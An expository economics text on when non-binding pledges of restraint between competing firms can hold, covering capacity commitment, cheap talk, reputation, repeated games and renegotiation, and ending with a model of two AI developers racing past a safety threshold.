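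*Dynamic Duopoly* (Benoit and Krishna, 1987) models two firms that choose both prices and quantities. When capacity is hard to adjust, the firms generally carry more of it than they use. The unused capacity is a cost of enforcing their agreement, so they cannot earn as much as a monopolist would. *Excess Capacity and Collusion* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1990) examines a narrower case, in which firms choose their capacity once, without coordinating, and then tacitly coordinate only their prices.

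When a firm builds spare capacity to support an agreement, rather than inheriting it, a competitor cannot easily tell whether the firm means to punish a breach or commit one. In the original example, a firm that builds capacity for 30 and then makes only 15 earns nothing after costs, whereas it would have earned 450 by building only what the pledge allows. Its competitor might reasonably conclude that it does not plan to stay within the limit.

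Spare capacity may also not help large groups of firms collude. *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints* (1999) argues that models of retaliation include a member's incentive to cheat but leave out a firm's incentive never to join. An outsider can profit from the members' high prices without restricting its own output. Once the model includes this choice, large cartels break down when demand is low and excess capacity is high, as economists had traditionally believed.

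Laboratory evidence also gives little support to the theory of retaliation. Normann and Fonseca ran experiments in which two or three sellers repeatedly set prices, and varied how much each could produce. Higher capacity led to lower prices, although prices fell less than Nash equilibrium predicts. Only pairs of sellers with low capacity showed signs of tacit collusion, in which sellers restrain themselves without an explicit agreement.

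Firms may still need to own some capacity before they can hold back from building more. In *A Dynamic Duopoly Investment Game without Commitment under Uncertain Market Expansion*, Boyer, Lasserre and Moreaux (2011) found that two firms in a growing market can jointly hold back from further investment only once both have capacity. A firm with no capacity has no revenue to lose if the other firm expands, so it has less to fear from a race to build.

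### Money that a firm can still recover or still owes

A large investment is not necessarily sunk. Maskin and Tirole cite installed capital "that has little scrap value" as one thing that can commit a firm to a course of action for a time. If the firm can resell the capital, using it costs the firm the resale price.

If the incumbent in the worked example could resell its capacity for 20 a unit, using a unit would cost it 30, made up of 10 in operating costs and 20 in lost resale value. After entry it would make about 26.7 units rather than 30 and sell the rest of its capacity. The entrant would earn about 278, more than its 250 setup cost, so the incumbent's investment would no longer keep the entrant out.

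The same resale value makes a pledge of restraint easier to keep. A firm that has capacity for 30 units and sticks to 15 can now sell the other half, so its gain from being the only firm to break the pledge falls from 450 to 156.25. This assumes the buyer is not a competitor who will use the capacity to flood the market.

A purchase contract can work in the same way. If a firm must pay for equipment it has ordered whether or not it takes delivery, the payment is effectively sunk even before the firm makes it. If the firm can cancel and lose only a deposit, the deposit is sunk but the firm can still avoid the rest of the price. When a company announces a huge investment in factories or AI computing facilities, the headline figure may include both kinds of spending, as well as some that the company has not yet contracted for.

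A firm normally has to repay its debts whether it keeps a pledge or breaks it, so the repayment should not affect its choice. Suppose a firm with capacity for 30 units owes 800 this year. It earns 900 if it keeps the pledge and 1,350 if it is the only firm to break it. Either amount is enough to repay the debt, so the firm gains 450 by breaking the pledge, with or without the debt.

If it owes 1,000, however, it can repay only by breaking the pledge. Suppose a default would cost the owners the company and later profits worth 500. If they keep the pledge, they end up with nothing, because the lender takes the 900 and the company. If they break it, they get 350 now and 500 later. The debt therefore raises their gain from breaking the pledge from 450 to 850. A lender could remove this added incentive by agreeing to postpone repayment while the firm held back, but the owners would still gain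 the original 450 by breaking the pledge.

### The sunk-cost fallacy

People sometimes continue with a project because of what they have already spent on it, even when they would do better to stop, which is called the sunk-cost fallacy. If a firm has to spend another 500 to finish a product that will bring in 400, it should abandon the product whether it has spent 100 so far or 10,000, because finishing it would lose another 100.

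Dixit's argument does not rely on this mistake. His incumbent uses its capacity because each unit sold after entry brings in more than the 10 it costs to make, and it would do the same if it had received the capacity for free.

The sunk cost fallacy can make a pledge less reliable even when the firm has good financial reasons to keep it. A developer might promise to abandon a product if safety tests go badly, but its managers may still press on to justify the money they have spent, even if abandoning the product would by then be the most profitable choice. Some managers who do this understand sunk costs, but they may expect to lose their jobs if they admit that the project failed, which is a future cost to them even if it is not one to the firm.

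It is hard to tell from a single breach whether a firm reasoned well or badly, because cheap production and the wish to justify past spending both push it towards release. Comparing firms that paid different prices for similar assets would be more informative. If the firms that paid more were more likely to break their pledges, and they did not owe more money or expect higher sales, the sunk cost fallacy would be a plausible explanation. Better decision-making could then help those firms keep their word, though it would not help a firm that correctly calculates that it can earn another 450 by breaking its pledge.

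## Can a pledge that binds nobody still change behaviour?

A non-binding pledge doesn't change the payoffs, so it can affect behaviour only by changing what firms expect of each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, changing those expectations makes no difference, because each firm does better by releasing, whatever it expects the other to do. For the same reason, *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) concludes that talking cannot help two people in a joint enterprise who each gain by slacking.

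A firm's expectations about its rival matter if it wants to keep its pledge as long as the rival does, or if the firms will meet again and each has a reputation to protect.

### Talking about plans

Suppose again that each firm fears an accident, so releasing alone is worth only 5, and that the firms now choose at the same time.

| | B holds | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds** | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 5 |
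| **A releases** | A 5, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which both firms hold and one in which both release. If A thinks B will hold with probability p, it expects 2 + 4p from holding and 4 + p from releasing, so it should hold only if p is above two thirds. Two firms that both prefer mutual restraint may therefore release because neither is confident enough that the other will hold.

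Suppose B announces that it will hold. If A believes this, A will hold, and B then gets 6 by keeping its word and 5 by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement self-committing because a speaker who expects to be believed has an incentive to do what he said.

This works only if A listens. There is always another equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, in which A ignores whatever B says, so B has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave like this. They think listeners start from what the words normally mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

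### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a non-binding pledge cannot be relied on to change behaviour in a stag hunt. Suppose B intends to release, perhaps because it doubts that A will hold. B gets 5 if A holds and 4 if A releases, so it wants A to hold and will promise to hold itself. A firm that intends to hold makes the same promise, so A cannot tell from the promise what B will do. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is not self-signalling, because B would want A to believe it even if it were false.

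Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring players to the better equilibrium. One reason to agree is that if B is confident of persuading A, it does better to hold and get 6. B gains by lying only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A will release anyway. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, note that experiments at the time also seemed to favour the more optimistic view.

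The objection would not apply if a firm that released alone got 3, for example because regulators and journalists would all target it. A firm planning to release would then want its rival to release too, which would give it 4, so it would have no reason to promise restraint. But competitors are seldom in that position, because a firm that goes to market usually earns more if its rival stays out.

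Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The speaker gains from the competitor's cut even if it never intends to make its own. They think antitrust law is right to disapprove of such conversations because the talk may work anyway.

### When the speaker's payoffs are in doubt

Aumann's objection is harder to dismiss when a firm does not know its rival's payoffs. In an example from Baliga and Morris, two firms decide whether to invest in a new technology that returns 100 to each of them, but only if both invest. Investing is the cooperative choice, like holding in the two-firm game. Firm 2's cost is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. If it is 110, firm 1 will never invest. If firm 2 invested, it would gain 10 at most four times in five and lose 90 at least one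 time in five, an average loss of at least 10. Firm 2 therefore does not invest, so firm 1 doesn't either.

Whether firm 1 can solve this by announcing its cost depends on how firm 2's investment affects firm 1. Suppose firm 1 loses 1 whenever firm 2 invests, whatever firm 1 does. A high-cost firm 1 then has no reason to claim a low cost, so firm 2 can believe the announcement, and both firms invest when firm 1's cost is low. Now suppose firm 1 instead gains 1 whenever firm 2 invests, which makes joint investment more attractive to firm 1. A high-cost firm 1 would then claim a low cost to get firm 2 to invest, so firm 2 cannot believe the claim, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium.

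Competitors who pledge restraint have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose A is cautious and would get 5 from releasing alone, while B is equally likely to be cautious too or to be bold, in which case it would get 9 from releasing alone. If A believes B's promise to hold, a cautious B gets 6 instead of 4 and a bold B gets 9 instead of 4. Both types will therefore make the promise, so A can't learn B's type from it. A can expect B to hold with a probability of at most one half, which is less than the two thirds A needs to hold as well, so A releases. Baliga and Morris prove that one firm's talk never conveys anything if the listener has only two choices and the speaker always wants the listener to make the same one.

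That proof does not cover cases in which both firms speak. In another of their examples, each firm's cost may be low, medium or high, and a medium-cost firm will invest only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will. It can send a message that leads the other firm to invest a third of the time, or one that leads it to invest half the time. It chooses the first because it will then know for certain when the other is going to invest. A high-cost firm never invests and wants the other to invest as often as possible, so it chooses the second. Firms that exchange pledges could in principle reveal something about themselves in this way, but the example depends on carefully chosen costs.

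Talk can also fall short when firms want to coordinate but disagree about how. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, modelled potential entrants to a market with room for only one. He found that talking beforehand helps them avoid a clash but cannot coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Competitors choosing a common safety threshold could have a similar problem if each wants it set just above the level its own product has reached.

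### The chain-store paradox

Selten's chain-store paradox (1978) shows why meeting repeatedly may not be enough to make firms keep their word in order to be trusted later. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

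In the 20th town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it will share the market and the competitor will enter. Since this will happen whatever the chain does in the 19th town, it has no reason to fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Every competitor therefore enters, and the chain earns 40. Yet fighting early entrants to deter later ones looks sensible, because the chain would earn 91 if it kept 17 competitors out and shared with the last three. Selten thought that well-informed people would not act on the argument for always sharing, and he looked for the explanation in the limits of human reasoning.

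The same argument applies to a firm that hopes to earn trust by keeping a series of pledges. If everyone knows that it will break the last one, it gains nothing by keeping the one before.

In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), all the players are fully rational, but competitors see a small chance that the incumbent benefits from a price war. An incumbent that doesn't benefit can then fight to make competitors think that it might. Suppose the chance is one in ten, and an entrant would gain as much from a peaceful response as it would lose in a price war. The incumbent would then be certain to fight any entrant until only four competitors had yet to decide whether to enter, and the earlier competitors stay out because they know this.

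Even a tiny chance that an incumbent is committed to fighting entrants has a large effect. In one model, reducing that chance from one in ten to one in a thousand would only move the first entry from the third-last competitor to the ninth-last. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also found that fighting early entrants can be rational because it deters later ones.

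### An insincere firm that keeps its word

The same kind of doubt can make an insincere firm keep its pledge for a while. Suppose A and B develop three generations of a product. In each generation, A chooses first and B responds, with the original payoffs: 6 each if both hold, 2 for A and 9 for B if only B releases, and 4 each if both release. B has pledged to hold whenever A does. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is sincere, meaning that it will keep the pledge even when breaking it would bring a higher payoff. An insincere B wants the highest total payoff over the three generations.

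With these payoffs, A holds only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to follow. If there were just one round, A would release.

In the third round, an insincere B will release if A has held, because it has no reputation left to protect. A will therefore hold only if by then it thinks B is at least 50% likely to be sincere.

In the second round, an insincere B's best choice depends on what A expects it to do. If A were certain that an insincere B would break its word, A would take a kept promise as proof of sincerity and hold again in the third round. An insincere B would then do better to keep its word, earning 6 and then 9 rather than 9 and then 4. But if A were certain that an insincere B would keep its word, seeing B do so would leave A's estimate of the chance of sincerity at 30%. A would then release in the third round, so an insincere B would do better to break its word in the second.

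In equilibrium, an insincere B therefore has to randomise, keeping its word in the second round with probability 3/7. A then sees a 60% chance that B will keep its word, half of it because B may be sincere. That is high enough for A to keep its own word. If B does the same, A raises its estimate that B is sincere to 50%. A then keeps its word in the third round with probability 3/5, so an insincere B has an expected payoff of 13 whether it keeps or breaks its word in the second.

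An insincere B always keeps its word in the first round. It earns 6 and can expect 13 from the other two rounds, a total of 19. If it broke its word, it would earn 9 and then 4 in each later round, a total of 17.

| Round | A's estimate that B is sincere | What A does | What an insincere B does if A holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | 30% | Holds | Holds with probability 3/7 |
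| 3, if B has held so far | 50% | Holds with probability 3/5 | Releases |

If A were sure that B was insincere, each would earn only 12 over the three rounds. Because A is unsure, an insincere B expects to earn 19 and A expects to earn 14.4. With ten rounds, B would keep its word for certain in the first eight.

A record of kept promises can therefore be very weak evidence that a firm is sincere. In the first round, A saw B keep its promise even though breaking it would have earned B 3 more. A still puts the probability that B is sincere at 30%, because either kind of firm would have kept the promise.

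### How far the reputation result extends

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved a related result for players who choose at the same time. If one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat (cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move), the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor.

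The limit can be high, however. With the payoffs above and a one-in-ten chance of tit-for-tat, the proof guarantees restraint only while more than 93 rounds remain, and even then only if the players avoid equilibria that are worse for both. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so restraint may last much longer than the proof guarantees. But the theorem gives no assurance to firms that expect to face only two or three such decisions.

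The effect also depends on what the doubt is about. If the only uncertainty is whether one player's payoffs make it prefer mutual cooperation in a single round, Kreps and colleagues find that both players defect throughout. Both know that the player whose payoffs are certain will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in earlier ones. The three-round example avoids this because A moves first and cannot take advantage of B after B has held.

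Cooperation can continue even if firm A has privately found out that firm B is insincere. Kreps and colleagues show that as long as B isn't sure that A knows, B will keep up the act and A will play along, because both benefit. A leaked memo could then end the cooperation by making B sure that A knows, even if A learns nothing new from it.

In all these models, firms gain trust by what they do. Announcing a pledge doesn't help by itself, since sincere and insincere firms would make the same announcement. But the wording can matter later. If B has promised not to release any product above a stated level of risk, a single release above that level shows that it broke its promise. Had it promised only to act responsibly, it could release the same product and claim to have kept its word.

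### When making a pledge is evidence of sincerity

A pledge shows that a firm is sincere only if an insincere firm would lose more by making it. Similarly, Spence argued in 1973 that a degree can show employers that a worker is able if less able workers find it harder to get one.

Making a pledge expensive isn't enough to make it credible. Suppose there is only one round, and A will hold only if B makes the pledge. Making it raises B's payoff from 4 to 6 if B is sincere, and from 4 to 9 if B is insincere. If every firm had to spend 3 on publicity to make the pledge, only insincere firms would make it, because they would gain 5 from it before that expense and sincere firms would gain only 2.

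The loss has to fall on firms that break their word. Suppose the pledge has attracted staff, customers and investors who would leave if B broke it, reducing B's payoff by L. A sincere B never incurs this loss. An insincere B now gets 9 − L by releasing alone and 6 by holding, so it still breaks its word if L is below 3 but holds if L is above 3. When L is above 3, A can rely on the pledge without knowing whether B is sincere. The threat of departures then has the same effect as the penalty in Schelling's promise game, although no contract or law imposes it.

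In this case both kinds of firm make the pledge, so A learns nothing about B from it. A can use the pledge to tell firms apart only if some of them would rather not make it. Suppose an insincere B is short of cash and cannot wait for the later market in safer products, so mutual restraint is worth only 3 to it. If it doesn't pledge, both firms release and it gets 4. If it pledges, it gets 3 by keeping the pledge or 9 − L by breaking it. When L is above 5, it prefers not to pledge, while a sincere firm still gains by pledging. A can then trust a firm that pledges and has good reason to be wary of one that does not.

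The people who hear a pledge may want different things from the firm. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker more or less credible to the first. Employees who would resign over a breach make B's pledge more believable to A. Investors can make it less believable if B has to assure them that it will sell its product as soon as it can. A firm may also make a pledge mainly to persuade a government not to regulate it, and care little whether its competitors believe it.

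### A large prize that comes only once

Now suppose that B has already paid for its product and that releasing it alone would bring an unusually large one-time payoff. Talk can no longer help the firms coordinate on holding, because B will release even if it is sure that A will hold.

A firm can still have reason to protect its reputation by keeping its word when the prize for breaking it is somewhat larger. In the three-round example, an insincere B expects 13 from the last two rounds if it keeps its word in the first and 8 if it breaks it, so it will keep its word in the first round as long as releasing alone then is worth less than 11. With ten rounds, the limit would be 25. But if a single release could win the whole market for good, B would have no later rounds in which to use its reputation with A.

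Whether B keeps its pledge would then depend on how much staff, customers and investors could make it lose immediately. If releasing alone is worth 9, a loss of more than 3 is enough to keep B to its pledge. If it is worth 60, the loss has to exceed 54. There is little reason to expect the loss to grow as fast as the gain. A firm with a dominant product can hire new staff, its customers may have no better alternative, and investors who would have objected to a breach for a small gain may welcome one for a large gain.

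If those losses are too small, A can rely only on its judgement of the people who run B. A should still keep its pledge only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same, and fewer firms will deserve that much confidence as the prize grows.

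## When can the threat of renewed competition keep a pledge in force?

Suppose the firms have already invested and the hold-or-release stage repeats without a known end, once for each new generation of the product. In every period A chooses first and B responds, with the original payoffs: 6 each if both hold, 9 for a firm that releases alone and 2 for the other, and 4 each if both release. Each firm knows that the other cares only about its profits, so neither can gain trust by seeming sincere. B may still keep its pledge if breaking it would end mutual restraint that profits both firms.

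### Three now against two in every later period

The simplest threat of this kind is grim trigger, under which a firm holds until either firm releases and then never holds again. *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that under this strategy even the player who broke the agreement goes on defecting. Once each firm expects the other to release in every later period, neither can do better than to release too. The threat is therefore subgame-perfect, unlike the incumbent's threat in the entry game.

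If A has held, B gains 3 by releasing, because it gets 9 instead of 6. It then loses 2 in every later period, because it gets 4 instead of 6. How much the later losses matter depends on B's discount factor d, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A loss of 2 in every later period is worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). This is at least 3 if

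d ≥ (9 − 6)/(9 − 4) = 0.6.

B breaks its pledge at a discount factor of 0.5, when the later losses have a present value of 2, but keeps it at 0.8, when their present value is 8.

A's discount factor does not matter because B sees A's choice before making its own. If A releases, B releases too, so A gets 4 rather than 6 in that same period and never has the chance to earn 9. If the firms chose at the same time, or if A could hide its release, A would face the same temptation as B, and both would need a discount factor of at least 0.6.

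The threshold also depends on how much each firm would earn if competition resumed. If each earned 5 instead of 4, B would need a discount factor of 0.75. If each earned 3, 0.5 would be enough. Firms are therefore harder to hold to a pledge when they would still earn good profits under open competition, or when they need money soon and so give less weight to later profits.

### What the folk theorem allows

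Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a much more general result. If a game has no known end, and the players can see each other's past actions and are patient enough, then any average payoffs they could achieve together can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as some equilibrium of the single-round game would give every player less. Results of this type are called folk theorems because game theorists knew of one in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

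Fudenberg and Maskin later replaced the single-round equilibrium with a lower standard, the payoff a player can secure even if the others try to minimize it. This makes no difference for A and B, because each can secure 4 by releasing and also gets 4 in the single-round equilibrium.

The theorem shows that restraint is possible, but does not predict that firms will choose it. Releasing in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are. The firms could also take turns, with A holding and B releasing in odd periods, the reverse in even periods, and permanent competition if either departs from the plan. Each firm's payoff then alternates between 9 and 2. A firm whose turn it is to hold gets 2 instead of 4 now, but 9 instead of 4 in the next period, so the plan works at any discount factor of at least 0.4. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.5 could therefore sustain this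 arrangement, in which one of them always has a product beyond the safety threshold on the market, but not permanent restraint by both.

Because there are so many equilibria, even a non-binding pledge can help both firms know which arrangement they are supposed to follow and what counts as a breach.

### A prize that ends the rivalry

At a discount factor of 0.95, the threat looks more than enough, provided A will still be able to compete. Keeping the pledge forever is worth 120 to B in total, while breaching it and then facing permanent competition is worth 85.

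Suppose instead that B might win the whole market permanently by releasing alone, and so earn 9 in every later period. B does better to break its pledge if the chance of this is above about 37%, so the pledge holds only if the chance that competition continues is at least 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. If the winner could earn 20 a period rather than 9, a 12% chance of winning outright would be enough to tempt B.

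The 0.63 figure also applies if the market might disappear after any period regardless of what the firms do, for example because a new technology makes both products obsolete. B then has less reason to protect later profits because it may never receive them.

### Breaches that nobody sees

The detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment rivals can see it, has a similar effect. Suppose B's discount factor is 0.9, so that keeping its pledge forever is worth 60. If B secretly breaks the pledge, it earns 9 in each period until A finds out and 4 in each period after that. Breaking the pledge is worth about 57 to B if A finds out after four periods and about 60.5 if A finds out after five. The pledge therefore holds only if A can detect a breach within four periods.

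That allowance seems generous if a period is a year. But if the market also has a one-in-four chance of disappearing each year, B's effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and a breach is then profitable if it stays hidden for two years. Secrecy also removes the advantage of the order of moves, because A can release without an immediate response from B.

### Unusually large stakes

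The pledge can also fail in a period when much more money is at stake than usual. With a discount factor of 0.8, B's later losses from a breach are worth 8. If all payoffs in the current period are m times their normal size, B gains 3m by releasing alone, so the pledge fails once m is above 8/3, or about 2.7.

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies the same problem among firms that tacitly keep their prices high. In the working version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), firms see how strong demand is before setting prices, and strong demand in one period does not make it more likely in the next. A firm that slightly undercuts the others in a boom captures a large market, but the price war that follows will take place mostly in ordinary times.

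The colluding firms in this model keep colluding in booms, but they lower their prices until cheating is no longer profitable. If they can choose only between the full monopoly price and the competitive price, however, collusion stops whenever demand is high enough. A and B face the same kind of all-or-nothing choice, because they can only hold or release. Firms with a graduated safety pledge might relax it rather than abandon it when the market is most profitable, which could be when the people it protects need it most.

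This argument works only if the boom is temporary. If payoffs tripled permanently, the later losses would triple along with the immediate gain, and the threshold would stay at 0.6.

Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their theory in the American railroads of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and cement prices. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of US manufacturing industries, gives it only partial support. Prices in industries with high margins did move more against the business cycle, as the model predicts, but the largest price falls in concentrated industries provided little evidence of price wars in either booms or recessions.

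### When the firms know the end

If the firms know which period is last, the threat of renewed competition has no force, for the same reason as in the chain-store paradox. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that both players then defect in every period, however many there are.

An unknown end date does not always keep a pledge in force. If the firms expect the chance of another period to keep shrinking towards zero, the future will eventually be worth too little to deter a breach. If both foresee that competition will return by then, the same backward reasoning applies.

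Benoit and Krishna proved in 1985 that a repeated game with a fixed end can still support cooperation if the game played in each round has several equilibria and each player does better in some than in others. The players can then reward cooperation or punish defection through the equilibrium they play in the final rounds.

The hold-or-release stage has only one equilibrium, but the firms may have other business with each other. Suppose that one period after the last product generation, each firm decides whether to adopt a common technical standard. Each gets 5 if both adopt it and 1 if neither does. A firm that adopts it alone gets 0, and the other gets 1. Adopting together and refusing together are both equilibria, so the firms can agree to adopt the standard if both have kept their pledges and to refuse it otherwise. By releasing in the last generation, B would gain 3 at once and lose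 4 a period later, so it holds if its discount factor is at least 0.75. It then also holds in every earlier generation, where it has more to lose.

This solution has an obvious weakness. After a breach, both firms would still gain by adopting the standard.

### Forgiveness after a breach

Grim trigger has the same weakness. After B has broken its pledge, each firm gets 4 a period, though each would get 6 if both went back to holding. B will suggest going back, and A has good reason to agree. But if B expects A to agree, it expects to gain 3 from a breach with no later loss.

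Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players who can talk to each other and believe that cooperation can last would abandon it for ever because one of them once cheated. They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a future that both players like less than another future it prescribes under different circumstances. Grim trigger fails this test because both firms prefer continued restraint to the permanent competition it prescribes after cheating.

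A punishment that benefits A can pass this test. Suppose that after B breaks its pledge, B has to hold for one period while A releases, and then both hold again. In the punishment period, B gets 2 and A gets 9. A has no reason to forgive B, because A does better by carrying out the punishment.

B gains 3 from the breach and loses 4 in the next period, so it is deterred if its discount factor is at least 0.75. It must also be willing to accept the punishment. Suppose the punishment restarts in the next period if B releases while being punished. B would gain 2 by refusing but lose 4 a period later, so it accepts if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Allowing for forgiveness therefore makes restraint somewhat harder to sustain with this simple punishment, but not impossible.

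Farrell and Maskin's general result applies to two sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game. Punishing a player requires a pair of actions that leaves that player worse off than under the agreement, even if it responds as well as it can, and leaves the other player at least as well off. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The example above does not depend on the general result, since each firm's incentives follow directly from the payoffs. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that almost every finite two-player game has at least one efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium when the players are patient.

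The form of the punishment also matters to people outside the two firms. Under grim trigger, A enforces a pledge not to release dangerous products by releasing dangerous products itself. Even the one-period punishment requires A to do this once. The punishment would never happen if both firms could see and respond to breaches as the model assumes, but a mistaken accusation could set it off. Retaliating with lower prices on existing products would avoid this danger, and could still enforce the pledge if it cost the offender enough.

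### Steps that a firm cannot take back

Some acts of restraint are difficult to reverse. A firm that scraps its machinery cannot bring it back into use next month. This protects its rival if the firm changes its mind, but it also prevents the firm from retaliating by reversing its restraint.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two identical players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never reduce it. Each player would like the other to cooperate more and would itself like to cooperate less. A player can therefore punish the other for failing to raise its cooperation only by refusing to raise its own further. The players cannot cooperate fully at the outset, because neither would then have any further increase to withhold. They have to increase cooperation gradually, and they never quite reach full cooperation.

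Suppose two firms each want the other to scrap 1,000 machines. Scrapping a machine costs its owner 1 a period and is worth 2 a period to the rival, and both firms have a discount factor of 0.8. If both scrapped everything at once, each would gain 1,000 a period. But a firm that kept its machines while its rival scrapped 1,000 would gain 2,000 a period, and the rival could do nothing about it.

The formula from Lockwood and Thomas gives the fastest plan that works: each firm scraps 375 machines in the first period, 234 in the second and 146 in the third, with each step 62.5% as large as the one before. If one firm skips the first step while its rival takes it, the rival scraps no more machines, and the firm that skipped gains 750 a period from then on. Carrying out the whole plan is worth the same on average, so a firm gains nothing extra by skipping the step. Any larger first step would make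 skipping it more profitable than carrying out the plan. At a discount factor of 0.5 or below, neither firm would scrap anything.

In this example the total approaches 1,000, because every machine costs the same to give up and is worth the same to the rival. If the costs rise smoothly as cooperation increases, the players stop further short of full cooperation. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's cases, full cooperation is a level of 1, and players with a discount factor of 0.8 start at 0.4 and never get beyond 0.8. Near full cooperation, another joint step brings almost no net benefit, but a player still saves an appreciable amount by not doing its share. The shortfall disappears as the discount factor approaches 1.

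Firms can find it easier to sustain restraint when they can reverse a little of it. Lockwood and Thomas found that letting players undo a small part of their cooperation makes cheating more profitable but also makes the punishment harsher, and the second effect is stronger. If the players can undo even a little and are patient enough, they can cooperate fully from the start.

### Spending money to remove the temptation

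A firm can also invest in something that makes a later breach less profitable. *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2019) analyses this possibility for climate treaties, which have no world government to enforce them. In each period of the model, countries invest in technology, see what the others have invested, and then decide how much to pollute. If any country breaks the agreement, they all go back to polluting and investing as they would without it.

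If the countries are patient enough, they can agree to pollute less and leave each country to choose its own investments. If they are less patient, the best agreement they can sustain requires them to invest more than would otherwise be efficient in clean technology, such as renewable energy, and less than would otherwise be efficient in equipment for extracting fossil fuels and in protection against a warmer climate. Investing this way reduces what a country would gain by polluting. If the countries care too little about the future, no amount of investment can sustain an agreement to pollute less.

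The same method could keep the pledge between A and B in force. At a discount factor of 0.5, B would otherwise break it, because it would gain 3 and lose later profits worth only 2. Suppose each firm can spend 0.5 at the start of each period to adapt its production line to a safer product. Adapting lowers the firm's payoff from releasing alone from 9 to 7 and changes nothing else. Once B has adapted its line, releasing alone gains it only 1. If competition returned, B would get 4 in each later period instead of 5.5, a loss worth 1.5 at the same discount factor. This loss exceeds the gain, so B holds.

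Two firms that could bind themselves would not spend this money, because it buys only credibility. Firms that cannot bind themselves do better by spending it, since they get 5.5 each instead of 4. Neither firm gains by saving the 0.5, because the other would see this and release in the same period, leaving the first firm with 4. Harstad and colleagues find the same difference between the two stages of their game. A country that invests too little faces retaliation before it can profit, whereas a country that pollutes benefits until the others find out.

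Unlike spare capacity, the adapted production line reduces the gain from cheating, so the firm with the most to gain from a breach should make the largest investment. Harstad and colleagues note that this contradicts the usual presumption that reluctant countries should be allowed to contribute less. Easier terms may persuade a reluctant party to sign, but it must still prefer to comply when it has a chance to cheat.

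Such investments can go too far, however. A firm whose whole business depends on safer products may not want to release a dangerous one even after its rival has, in which case its threat to retaliate is not credible. Harstad, Lancia and Russo, in *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties*, found that when clean technology is cheap, countries that are not patient enough for the ideal agreement must limit or tax investment in it to keep the threat of future punishment credible.

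## Can two firms approaching a safety threshold restrain themselves?

The firms in the repeated game faced the same payoffs in every period, whatever they had done before. Real developers build on their earlier work, so a firm that breaks a pledge may gain a lead that its rival can never close. Developers may also share a danger that gives them all a reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model both features together in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026, soon after the head of the AI company Anthropic called on developers to slow down. They ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention.

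### Speed, safety and shared risk

Each firm has a level of capability that it can raise but never lower. It picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

The safety threshold represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can influence. A firm on the threshold is pacing if it develops at the same speed, g.

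There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives, so a hazard of 0.9 means a chance of about 0.9% in each hundredth of a time unit. It depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, so only the more advanced firm affects it. The hazard may jump as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, and it never falls as the distance grows. After a pause begins, both firms remain at risk until the threshold rises to meet the frontier, because the capability still exists.

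Before any disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profit at a rate r, which must exceed α − β or the value of racing without a disaster would be infinite.

### What racing and pacing are worth

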